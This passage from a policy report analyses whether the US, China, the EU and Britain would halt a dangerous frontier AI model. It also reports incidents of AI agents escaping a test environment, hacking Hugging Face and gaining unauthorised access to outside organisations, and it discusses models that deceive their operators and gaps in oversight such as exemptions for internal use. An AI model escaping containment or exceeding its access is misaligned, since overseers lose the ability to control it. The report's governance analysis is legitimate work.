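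On 5 June, a national security directive instructed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Chatham House reports that some policy experts see it as a response to the Anthropic dispute. The directive would extend Hegseth's demand of Anthropic to all AI suppliers. If officials applied it strictly, the NSA would have to give up Mythos unless Anthropic supplied the model without limits on government use.

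The directive also weakens the argument that close ties between governments and developers help keep models safe. A developer usually knows its model's weaknesses before the customer does, so it makes sense for the contract to rule out tasks the model does badly. Agencies can still set such limits themselves and ask the company for its test results. But they have less reason to expect candour from a supplier that has watched Anthropic lose its contract. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of its Pentagon award.

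The rule depends on competition. If every leading developer refused to let its models fire weapons unsupervised, agencies would have to accept the limit, compel a developer to drop it, or do without the models.

### Maven and the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children.

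*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. That is about one target every minute and a half, although planners would have picked many of them well in advance. If an analyst needs two hours to check a target properly, checking 1,000 would take 250 analysts a full eight-hour day. Commanders can hire those analysts, take longer over the strikes, or do less checking.

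People disagree about how much of the blame belongs to AI. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the military's intelligence record did not reflect changes to the school's site. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had also contributed (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). The Pentagon had not released the review by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. In June, Amodei said that a person makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

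All of these accounts could be true. Software can process an outdated record as its designers intended, and officers can trust the result because the software is usually right. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Minab would then be a case of people relying too much on AI rather than of misalignment. Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have prevented it. Amodei said that if Claude was involved, the use was within the company's rules.

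The Pentagon does not seem to have stopped using Maven afterwards. US and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month, or more than 400 a day after the first day. In March, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an essay for Foreign Policy In Focus, notes that Maven had supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes, and that no rule requires a pause or an independent audit after an attack that kills many civilians. Engineers may have corrected the database or paused the software for a day without telling anyone, but a long pause would be hard to reconcile with so many strikes.

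The armed forces do suspend equipment that fails. In December 2023 they grounded every Osprey aircraft for three months after one crashed and killed eight airmen. But those deaths were among the Osprey's own crew, in peacetime, and other aircraft could do most of its work. Maven's victims were foreigners in a country the United States was bombing, and commanders wanted more targets at the time. The armed forces might suspend a misaligned model that endangered its operators, but would more likely keep using one whose mistakes harmed other people, as they did with Maven.

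Officials may also overrate what they would lose by pausing. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and number of strikes with victory. By November the war was still going on, and Iran was still attacking US forces. The supposed benefit to civilians is doubtful too. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the Pentagon's early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm rose, though that alone does not prove that Maven caused the increase. A government's reluctance to stop using a system depends on what officials believe it does for them, and they can hold that belief for years without checking it.

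### A supplier punished, or a model given up

The dispute over Claude supports two opposite conclusions. One is that the government wanted a powerful model without limits and punished the developer for insisting on some, much as the argument from the four premises predicts. The other is that the government's stake in a model does not stop it from giving the model up, since it dropped one of the best models in the world over a contract term while at war.

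More evidence supports the view that the government punished Anthropic. Lin found that the government had retaliated. Hegseth had threatened to compel supply, and the June directive extended his demand to every AI company. Amodei warned that Claude was unreliable for autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon gave no sign of wanting to investigate this before it demanded the right to use Claude that way. Still, refusing a supplier's limits is different from refusing to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic never said that the Pentagon should stop using Claude, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

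The third premise overlooks a point that supports the other reading, which is that an agency's attachment to a particular model seems to be a weak obstacle when senior officials want it gone. They decided to get rid of Claude even though the agency had two years of familiarity with it and it had a Top Secret clearance and a place in the main targeting system. But they did so because they wanted fewer restrictions, and they never went without a frontier model.

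Stronger evidence of restraint would be a security agency immediately removing its best model because it had behaved dangerously, even without an equally good replacement. This may already have happened in secret. An agency that caught a model deceiving its operators would have good reason to keep quiet, since announcing it would reveal the weakness to adversaries. Secrecy also hides how much intelligence work already relies on frontier models, and whether agencies have kept enough trained staff to do that work by hand. Agencies may therefore turn down more models, and be much less prepared to do without them, than the public record suggests.

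## China: state promotion together with political control

Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won in one of two courts. A Chinese developer would have little hope of doing the same to its own government, which can keep a chatbot off the market, cancel a share sale or put executives under investigation, and is unlikely to be overruled by judges. Beijing can therefore stop a model more easily than Washington can. It is harder to say whether it would want to, because the same officials have promised to make China a world leader in AI.

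### What Beijing pays for

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a three-stage national AI plan. China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, according to ChinAI Archive's *The Plan*.

Since then the emphasis has moved from inventing AI towards using it. The "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council (2025) issued in August 2025, aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Officials are to support adoption through state investment and government purchasing. The five-year plan adopted in March 2026 continues this policy at length but has only half a sentence on general AI, about "actively exploring pathways" towards it (translation hosted by WKO, the Austrian chamber of commerce). Beijing could halt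 the newest model and still meet most of these aims with older ones. But the plan also provides for feasibility studies of ultra-large computing clusters and promises "extraordinary measures" for AI and other advanced fields, as MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports.

Much of the money comes through guidance funds, which invest state capital in industries that Beijing favours. According to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, these funds have raised commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) over two decades, and nearly a quarter of their capital between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms. In January 2025 two ministries set up a 60-billion-yuan fund for young AI companies. In December 2025 the central government put 100 billion yuan into a venture fund for strategic industries, hoping to attract a trillion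 yuan in all (Caixin Global, *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries*, 2025). State-linked investors joined more than 140 AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than ten annually before 2018, according to Fortune (2026).

The state spreads this money widely and lets many of the recipients fail. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, and Wang cites a count of roughly 80,000 AI companies that closed or deregistered within two years. Beijing's stake is therefore mostly in the industry rather than in any one company, and halting one developer would do it little harm while several others were selling similar models. Local officials, however, change posts every three to five years and need results to show by then, so they have a reason to play down warnings about a local company.

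In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres. At least 80% of the technology would be Chinese, and two state telecoms companies would run most of the sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had projected this sum 18 months earlier. It comes to about $60 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the largest American cloud companies expect to invest in 2026. (Chinese technology companies also build data centres with their own money, so the gap between the two countries is smaller than that.)

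Electricity is China's strong point. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of power supply that could help China narrow the gap with the US. Local governments cut electricity bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres if they use domestic chips (Semafor, *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills*, 2025). Tom's Hardware reported that the discount lowers the price to about 5.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia.

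The discounts partly offset higher electricity costs that Beijing caused. In September 2025 it banned certain Nvidia chips, which use less power than their Chinese equivalents, to make companies buy domestic ones. The ban handicapped China's own AI developers for the sake of independence from American suppliers. It shows that the government will give up some capability now if it expects a strategic benefit later, although the ban had nothing to do with safety.

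### The embrace of DeepSeek

DeepSeek was a fairly obscure laboratory funded by its founder's hedge fund until January 2025, when it released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best at a much lower reported cost. On 17 February, President Xi Jinping met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and other entrepreneurs in Beijing. Local governments hurried to put DeepSeek's models into public services, and the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "digital employees" built on them.

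The attention also brought restrictions. News reports in March 2025 described DeepSeek staff having to hand in their passports. A year later, China's economic planning agency told the developers Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to take American investment without permission, according to Fortune.

In June 2026 DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in its first round of outside funding. The largest backer was Liang, with around 20 billion yuan, the South China Morning Post reported, though early reports had named the state's semiconductor fund as the lead investor. The state's AI fund put in 1 billion yuan (TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026)), which bought about 0.25 per cent of the company at a valuation of about 400 billion. Yet the fund is the only outside investor with voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside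 money for the first time*. If DeepSeek's next model never appeared, the loss would barely affect the state's finances, but it would matter a great deal to officials who had presented the company as proof that China can match America.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in military work, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI. But Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen Chinese military procurement notices that year mentioned DeepSeek. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, an army can run a copy without the company's help and would keep it even if Beijing halted the next model. To keep a model from spreading this way, Beijing would have to act before the weights were published.

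### How a public chatbot gets approved

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They apply to services for the public in China and exempt models that a company develops or uses only internally. A company that wants to launch a chatbot goes through roughly these steps:

1. It filters the training data. It samples each source and throws out any in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.
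2. It writes a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It also writes 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer, so that it cannot pass by refusing every question about China.
3. It tests the model, writes up the results and talks informally with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.
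4. It files the application, and officials question the model themselves over several rounds.
5. The CAC adds the service to its public list, and the company can launch.

Most of these numbers come from the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions' summary of a national standard in force since November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would struggle to pass the official tests. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes those tests as the hard part and an older registration system for algorithms as largely a formality. By the end of March 2025 the CAC had listed 346 services, including DeepSeek's (China Daily, *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2025).

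Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata for these labels and warn users. The labels help against fraud and fake news, but they do not affect whether a model is safe to run.

### How much of this concerns dangerous models

ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* describes a set of 31 risks, divided into five groups, as one of the standard's two core components.

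| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright or trade secrets |
| Rights of other people | 7 | Harm to privacy, reputation or health |
| Sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers, for example in medicine |

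About a quarter of the risks fall under socialist values, and some of those, such as terrorism, would be on most countries' lists. The political risks matter more than this share suggests, because companies must list at least 200 keywords for each risk in that group but only 100 for each kind of discrimination. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called information control a central goal of the three main sets of AI rules China wrote between 2021 and 2023.

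None of the 31 risks in the standard is loss of control or help with building weapons. A 2024 technical document that preceded the standard told developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these risks. In September 2025 a body under the CAC's guidance published a second version of its voluntary AI safety framework, which discusses loss of control more fully. The five-year plan promises risk management over a model's whole life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but gives no level of risk at which work must stop.

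The test is also poorly suited to finding misalignment. Under the 2024 document, a model passed if at least 90% of its sampled answers were acceptable. That may be a sensible standard for rude or inaccurate chatbots, but a model that hid what it had done in one job out of fifty would pass easily, even if the test checked for this. The exemption for internal use leaves a larger gap, because a developer could train a dangerous model and use it for its own research without applying for approval.

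The Chinese government already has officials who routinely test AI models and are used to refusing approval. It could add questions about hacking or deception to the test banks without a new law, which the White House could not do under its 2025 plan. For now, a refusal by the Cyberspace Administration of China only restricts access to the model, and the company can continue developing it.

### The police as customers

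The best measurements of how Chinese government contracts affect AI companies come from facial recognition, which police use to identify people in surveillance video. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared companies' software output before and after they won police contracts. Because any government contract brings money and a respectable client, the economists isolated the effect of data by comparing contracts from police forces that had many cameras, and so plenty of training video, with contracts from forces that had few. Companies with the data-rich contracts went on to release substantially more software for commercial customers.

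With Andrew Kao, the same economists then studied why the police were buying. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), they matched 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. Local purchases of facial recognition and cameras jumped in the quarter after an episode of unrest. The purchases also seem to have worked. Some kinds of weather make protests more likely, and this effect was weaker in places that had already invested heavily in the technology. Companies that won contracts produced about 49% more software in the two years afterwards than before. (Companies in a booming industry would have grown anyway, so the comparison between data-rich and data-poor contracts is better evidence that the state's custom helped.)

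This adds to the third premise a motive that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic did not reveal, which is that a government may buy AI to keep itself in power. Officials who believe that a system prevents revolts have more to lose by switching it off than a general who wants more targets. However, the studies measured purchases and innovation, and never observed a government deciding whether to give up a system that had gone wrong. Facial recognition is also an imperfect guide to chatbots, because the police could supply useful camera data to the companies they hired, whereas political control mostly takes data away from language model developers.

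### Ant Group and the platform crackdown

The strongest evidence that Beijing will hurt companies it has favoured comes from 2020 to 2022. Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, was about to sell more than $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. It would have been the largest share sale in history and a triumph for Shanghai's new technology market. China's national pension fund owned part of Ant.

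On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, gave a speech accusing regulators of stifling innovation. They summoned him on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's share sale, two days before trading was due to begin. Regulators had a serious reason for concern. Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks would bear nearly all the losses if borrowers stopped paying. Ma had also embarrassed the regulators in public. It is impossible to say how much each reason influenced the decision, and the same would probably be true of any Chinese decision to halt an AI model.

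Regulators then fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) and went on to target Tencent, Meituan and other internet companies, as Wang recounts. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company DiDi listed in New York, they opened a cybersecurity investigation into it and had its apps removed from app stores for a year and a half. DiDi had beaten Uber in China and was one of the country's clearest national champions. Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value.

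Beijing was thus willing to accept large losses of money and prestige, and it acted before any disaster. But Ant's payment app kept working, and people who already had DiDi on their phones could still order a car. The regulators stopped the companies' growth and left existing services alone, much as Barnett's scheme would do with AI.

Officials later changed course. In July 2023 regulators closed the Ant case with a fine of about $1 billion. In February 2025 Ma attended the same meeting with Xi as Liang, and a law to promote private business followed that spring. By 2024, however, venture capital fundraising had fallen to its lowest level in almost a decade. Wang blames this partly on the crackdown, along with earlier financial rules and American restrictions. Officials who remember those years have learned that they can discipline an industry and that doing so can reduce investment.

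Frontier AI differs from payments and taxis because restraining it could let a rival pull ahead. That danger, which weighs heavily in the illustrative rule for halting, was close to zero in Chinese consumer lending, since no American company was waiting to take over the market. Many officials also thought that consumer apps were drawing talent and capital away from chips and other strategic industries, so hurting the platforms could look like a way of competing with the United States.

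Semiconductors, a technology that China contests with the United States, are a closer comparison. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators targeted the head of the state's main chip fund and several other people connected with it. The government punished individuals but renewed the fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, more than in either earlier round.

### What American chip controls do to Beijing's incentives

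The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since revised the rules many times, sometimes loosening them. In April 2025 it banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, then allowed them again a few months later. Chinese developers also rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes this harder by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access completely.

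The controls give Beijing a reason to spend. It set up the 60-billion-yuan AI fund days after Washington tightened them in January 2025, and many of its subsidies now require the use of Chinese chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the policy has backfired by feeding a race for AGI and blocking progress towards international rules on AI safety. DeepSeek built R1 despite the controls, but Liang said in 2024 that the company's problem was access to chips, never money, which suggests that the controls do slow Chinese developers down.

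American export controls on chips have a mixed effect on the chances of a halt. A China short of chips is less likely to build a model that beats its rivals, and a longer American lead gives Washington more time to pause. Halting one model would also waste less in China than in America, because other Chinese developers badly need the chips it would free. But Chinese officials who already believe that Washington wants to hold China back will be very suspicious of any proposal to slow down. The Cairo Review observes that the more American companies describe AI as both a danger to humanity and a lead to protect from China, the more their safety arguments sound like containment to Beijing. A laggard that expects to be shut out may also take more risks to catch up, as some formal race models predict.

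### Would Beijing stop a leading Chinese model?

People who think Beijing would stop a model that deceived its operators can point to the Party's fear of anything it does not control. An American engineer would see the deception as a technical fault, but a Chinese security official might see it as disobedience in a system that helps run the police and local government. Beijing could act without a court's approval or a new law, and it was willing to halt the growth of DiDi, a popular company, for 18 months. Its plans also depend more on wide use of AI than on having the best model, and while China is behind, stopping a model would not mean giving up first place.

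The opposite view starts from what happened after the crackdown. Beijing wants its private laboratories to succeed and knows that heavy intervention could drive away the engineers on whom they depend. The Cairo Review therefore expects it to go on steering companies through licences, computing power and state contracts, and lists five conditions under which it might take harsher control:

- an indispensable laboratory that resists the state's guidance
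- a serious safety or political incident
- a war or acute crisis, for instance over Taiwan
- an American model that crosses a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies with other priorities
- laboratories that rely on foreign computing or capital in ways Beijing cannot accept

Only the second has much to do with safety, and it requires something to have gone wrong already. The fourth would probably lead Beijing to take over its laboratories to speed them up.

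The second view seems stronger for the kind of model at issue here, though the evidence is thin on both sides. Beijing has often stopped companies over political defiance, financial risk and control of data, which officials understand well and can recognise. Misalignment that shows up in a few tests and divides experts is harder to recognise, and the approval system does not check for it. Beijing has also not yet had to make the decision, because the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by some months.

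Suppose that changed, and a laboratory in Hangzhou had the nine-month lead and ambiguous test results of the earlier imagined case. The CAC could keep the model from the public without an announcement. Officials would probably also cut off foreign access, move the model to a guarded state data centre and forbid the company to publish the weights. These measures would restrict access but leave the model running for the government, where a misaligned model could do the most harm.

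## Europe and Britain: do states with less at stake restrain more?

If a stake in frontier AI makes a government less willing to stop it, governments with less at stake should regulate it more strictly and loosen their rules as they start to invest. The European Union (EU) and Britain offer a test. Both are rich and have experienced regulators, but American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models. (Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google owns it.) The EU has binding rules for these models and Britain does not, so a small stake is evidently not enough to produce strict regulation.

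### What Brussels can do about a dangerous model

The AI Act's duties for the most capable models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and order the developer to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

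Unlike China's content standard, the European rules cover loss of control. It is one of four risks in the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply, along with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Developers set their own limits on acceptable risk, but those that sign the code promise not to go ahead with a model that exceeds them.

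The Commission soon had reason to use its powers. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 developers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had considered the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient.

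Asked by a journalist about the OpenAI incidents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No government in this comparison has made a clearer public threat to remove a frontier model because its developer could not control it. So far, the Commission has sent questions and a warning but has not announced any withdrawal.

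It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Zhang Ying (2026), in an article for the Chinese site Huxiu, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI's agent was in internal testing when it escaped. Lawyers disagree about how far the exclusion goes, but on a strict reading a company could train a misaligned model and use it privately for years without the EU requiring a safety test. China's exemption for internal use leaves the same gap.

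The Commission is also short of staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Without more testers, the Commission would have to rely heavily on developers' own evidence when deciding whether to withdraw their models.

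### Which rules the Union postponed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the Act's rules on "high-risk" systems were due to apply. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit.

| Rules | Who mainly bears the cost | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
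|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement of duties for general-purpose models | Mostly American and Chinese developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Companies across the economy that sell or use them | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | Makers of products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate child abuse images or sexual images without consent | Makers of image generators | None | 2 December 2026 |

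According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the official reason for the delay is that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds a second aim, to reduce the regulatory burden. The first reason is a good one, since a bank cannot easily comply with a requirement that nobody has turned into a testable specification. But the Commission originally proposed to link the delay to the readiness of the standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems. The final law gives companies until then even if the standards are ready sooner, so lawmakers seem to have also wanted to reduce the burden.

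The pattern partly fits the argument about stakes. The EU eased rules that would have cost European banks, employers and manufacturers money, and kept those that fall mainly on foreign developers. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy had wanted the reverse, to protect the frontier developers they hoped to have.

It fits the second prediction less well. The Commission was planning AI gigafactories while it worked on the omnibus, and a fund it backs has since bought part of Mistral. If investment weakened restraint, the rules for the most capable models should have softened, but the omnibus gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But the public investment is still small, and Europe might behave differently if one of its own companies took the lead.

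The Act has always exempted AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the area where European governments have the most at stake. This may be because the EU treaties leave national security to member states. Under the exemption, the Commission could order a chatbot off the market while a European army kept using a version built only for military work.

### The British law that has not arrived

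Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test frontier models. The Labour Party won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the aim in vaguer terms.

In February 2025, a month after ministers launched their growth plan for AI, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The Guardian reported that month that ministers had delayed the promised AI bill to align with the Trump administration, and that they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

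The institute's new name is weak evidence of a retreat from safety, because the topics it dropped, bias and free speech, have little to do with misalignment, and it kept studying loss of control. The lack of an AI law is stronger evidence. The King's Speech of May 2026 announced 37 bills, none of them devoted to AI. One of the bills would let companies test new products under temporarily relaxed rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

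According to AI Minister Kanishka Narayan, the institute reported in May 2026 that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He also told Parliament that an agent in one of the institute's own tests had acted beyond what its operators intended. The institute stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published the results. In this case a government body halted work it wanted to do, but it did not have to give up a lead over a rival to do so.

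*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten things Britain lacks, including a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, a legal right to test models, and a duty to report incidents. Developers cooperate voluntarily, and a company doesn't have to act if the institute's assessment of its model differs from its own. The Commission does have power over developers, but it has only a few dozen evaluators, compared with over a hundred technical experts in Britain.

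British ministers now sound more alarmed than most. In October, Narayan told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs a letter in which the institute warned that capabilities could outrun the ability to control them (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham proposed that humans always be able to intervene, developers be open about risks, independent experts check their work, and AI serve good ends.

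Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt these principles as a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs it in 2027. For now, he is asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help. The only bill in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) is about cyber security. It would impose duties on data centres and on essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers, but would not regulate the training or release of models. The Cabinet Office has said that the scheme might also cover AI that evades human oversight (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). That would mainly help hospitals withstand an escaped model, and would not let anyone stop a developer from building one.

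Britain's small share of the industry has evidently not left it free to legislate. The government hopes AI will bring growth, and it needs developers' goodwill because, without a law, they can refuse the institute's testers. The institute's access also depends on Washington, and in 2026 US officials asked companies to withhold models from British testers. A law requiring access would reduce the need for goodwill, but British courts would struggle to enforce it against a company that kept its models in California.

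Britain also has a commercial reason to favour safety. The Commons committee thinks the country could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, which means checking that systems are safe. This industry would have more customers if other countries required more checks. A stake in AI can therefore encourage regulation, although assurance companies would gain little from a ban on building a model.

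### What the Paris Call asks of its signatories

On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussions (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Britain is not on the list of signatories either.

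In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The companies also promise outside testing and ways to shut models down. But the Call sets no shared limit on risk, so each company decides when to shut down its own models. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak.

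The signatories of the Call are not consistently those with less at stake. France and Canada signed despite having national champions in Mistral and Cohere. Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia signed, but the governments of their home countries, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain, did not. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, though they would lose far more from a halt than Norway would. The most likely explanation is that signing requires very little sacrifice, in which case the list of signatories cannot show who would accept a restriction that required a large one.

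### Other explanations for the differences

The EU may regulate more because its institutions are built to do so. The Commission has a small budget and no army, but it has decades of experience in setting rules for goods sold across Europe. Its powers to withdraw and recall models come from product-safety law, which provides similar powers over dangerous goods such as faulty toasters. Britain has usually preferred to let existing regulators deal with AI in their own industries.

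Public opinion is a less convincing explanation. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, a larger share than in France or Germany, yet US federal law on AI is less strict than EU law.

American pressure makes Britain's case especially hard to interpret. Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" on AI rules at the United Nations in September, hours after Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). A government that depends on the United States for defence and trade might avoid regulating American companies even if it had no stake in AI. The EU kept its frontier AI rules despite similar pressure, but it represents a much larger market.

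A change of government can also matter more than a change in stakes. In September 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* described frontier regulation as government policy in the United States, China, the EU and Britain. An executive order from President Biden then required American developers to report their largest training runs and share test results. Trump revoked it on his first day in office, although the change of government had barely altered the country's stake in AI.

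Most of the leading American AI developers are in California, so the state has a lot of tax revenue and jobs to lose, but it has no army to equip or foreign rival to beat. In 2024 its governor vetoed a bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed a weaker law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. California's economic stake therefore did not prevent disclosure rules, though it may have helped defeat the bill that could have kept a model off the market.

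The biggest problem with the comparison is that Europe can stop the sale of an American model but not its development. In the illustrative rule for halting, the Commission's own stake, S, is close to zero, but so is the reduction in risk from a withdrawal. Suppose withdrawing a model from Europe lowered the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.8%. With L at 1,000, the harm avoided would be 2, and losing the model could easily cost European companies more than that. A withdrawal therefore makes sense mainly to put pressure on the developer. If losing European sales led the developer to fix the model everywhere, and the chance fell to 5%, the harm avoided would be 50.

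Europe's strictness is therefore poor evidence of how it would act if it had a model that could beat its rivals. The comparison gives some support to a narrower claim, that governments regulate more readily when the burden falls on foreigners. The 2023 negotiations and the omnibus fit this claim, as does the military exemption if governments wanted to keep control of their own systems. Britain does not fit, because its promised law would also have fallen largely on foreign companies.

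A better comparison would keep the law and the regulator the same and change only how much the government has at stake. The AI Act could provide one if a Mistral model and an American model of similar ability failed the same safety test. If the Commission ordered the American model off the market but gave Mistral more time, with no difference in danger to justify it, that would be strong evidence that having more at stake weakens restraint.

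## What the US government did about dangerous models in 2026

Only American authorities can stop an American developer from building and running a model, though the EU can take the model off the European market. In 2026, the Trump administration restricted several leading models, and in June a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer worldwide. These restrictions are the most direct test so far of the argument from the four premises, because the administration had promised to beat China by leaving developers alone.

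### Mythos and the order Trump postponed

The first restriction came from a developer, Anthropic, which in April limited Mythos to a small group of American technology companies and financial institutions because it feared that hackers could use the model against critical infrastructure. It called the scheme Project Glasswing. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites press reports that the White House then stopped Anthropic from letting in more companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good at hacking as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and by Britain's AI Security Institute, but officials paid less attention to who could use it.

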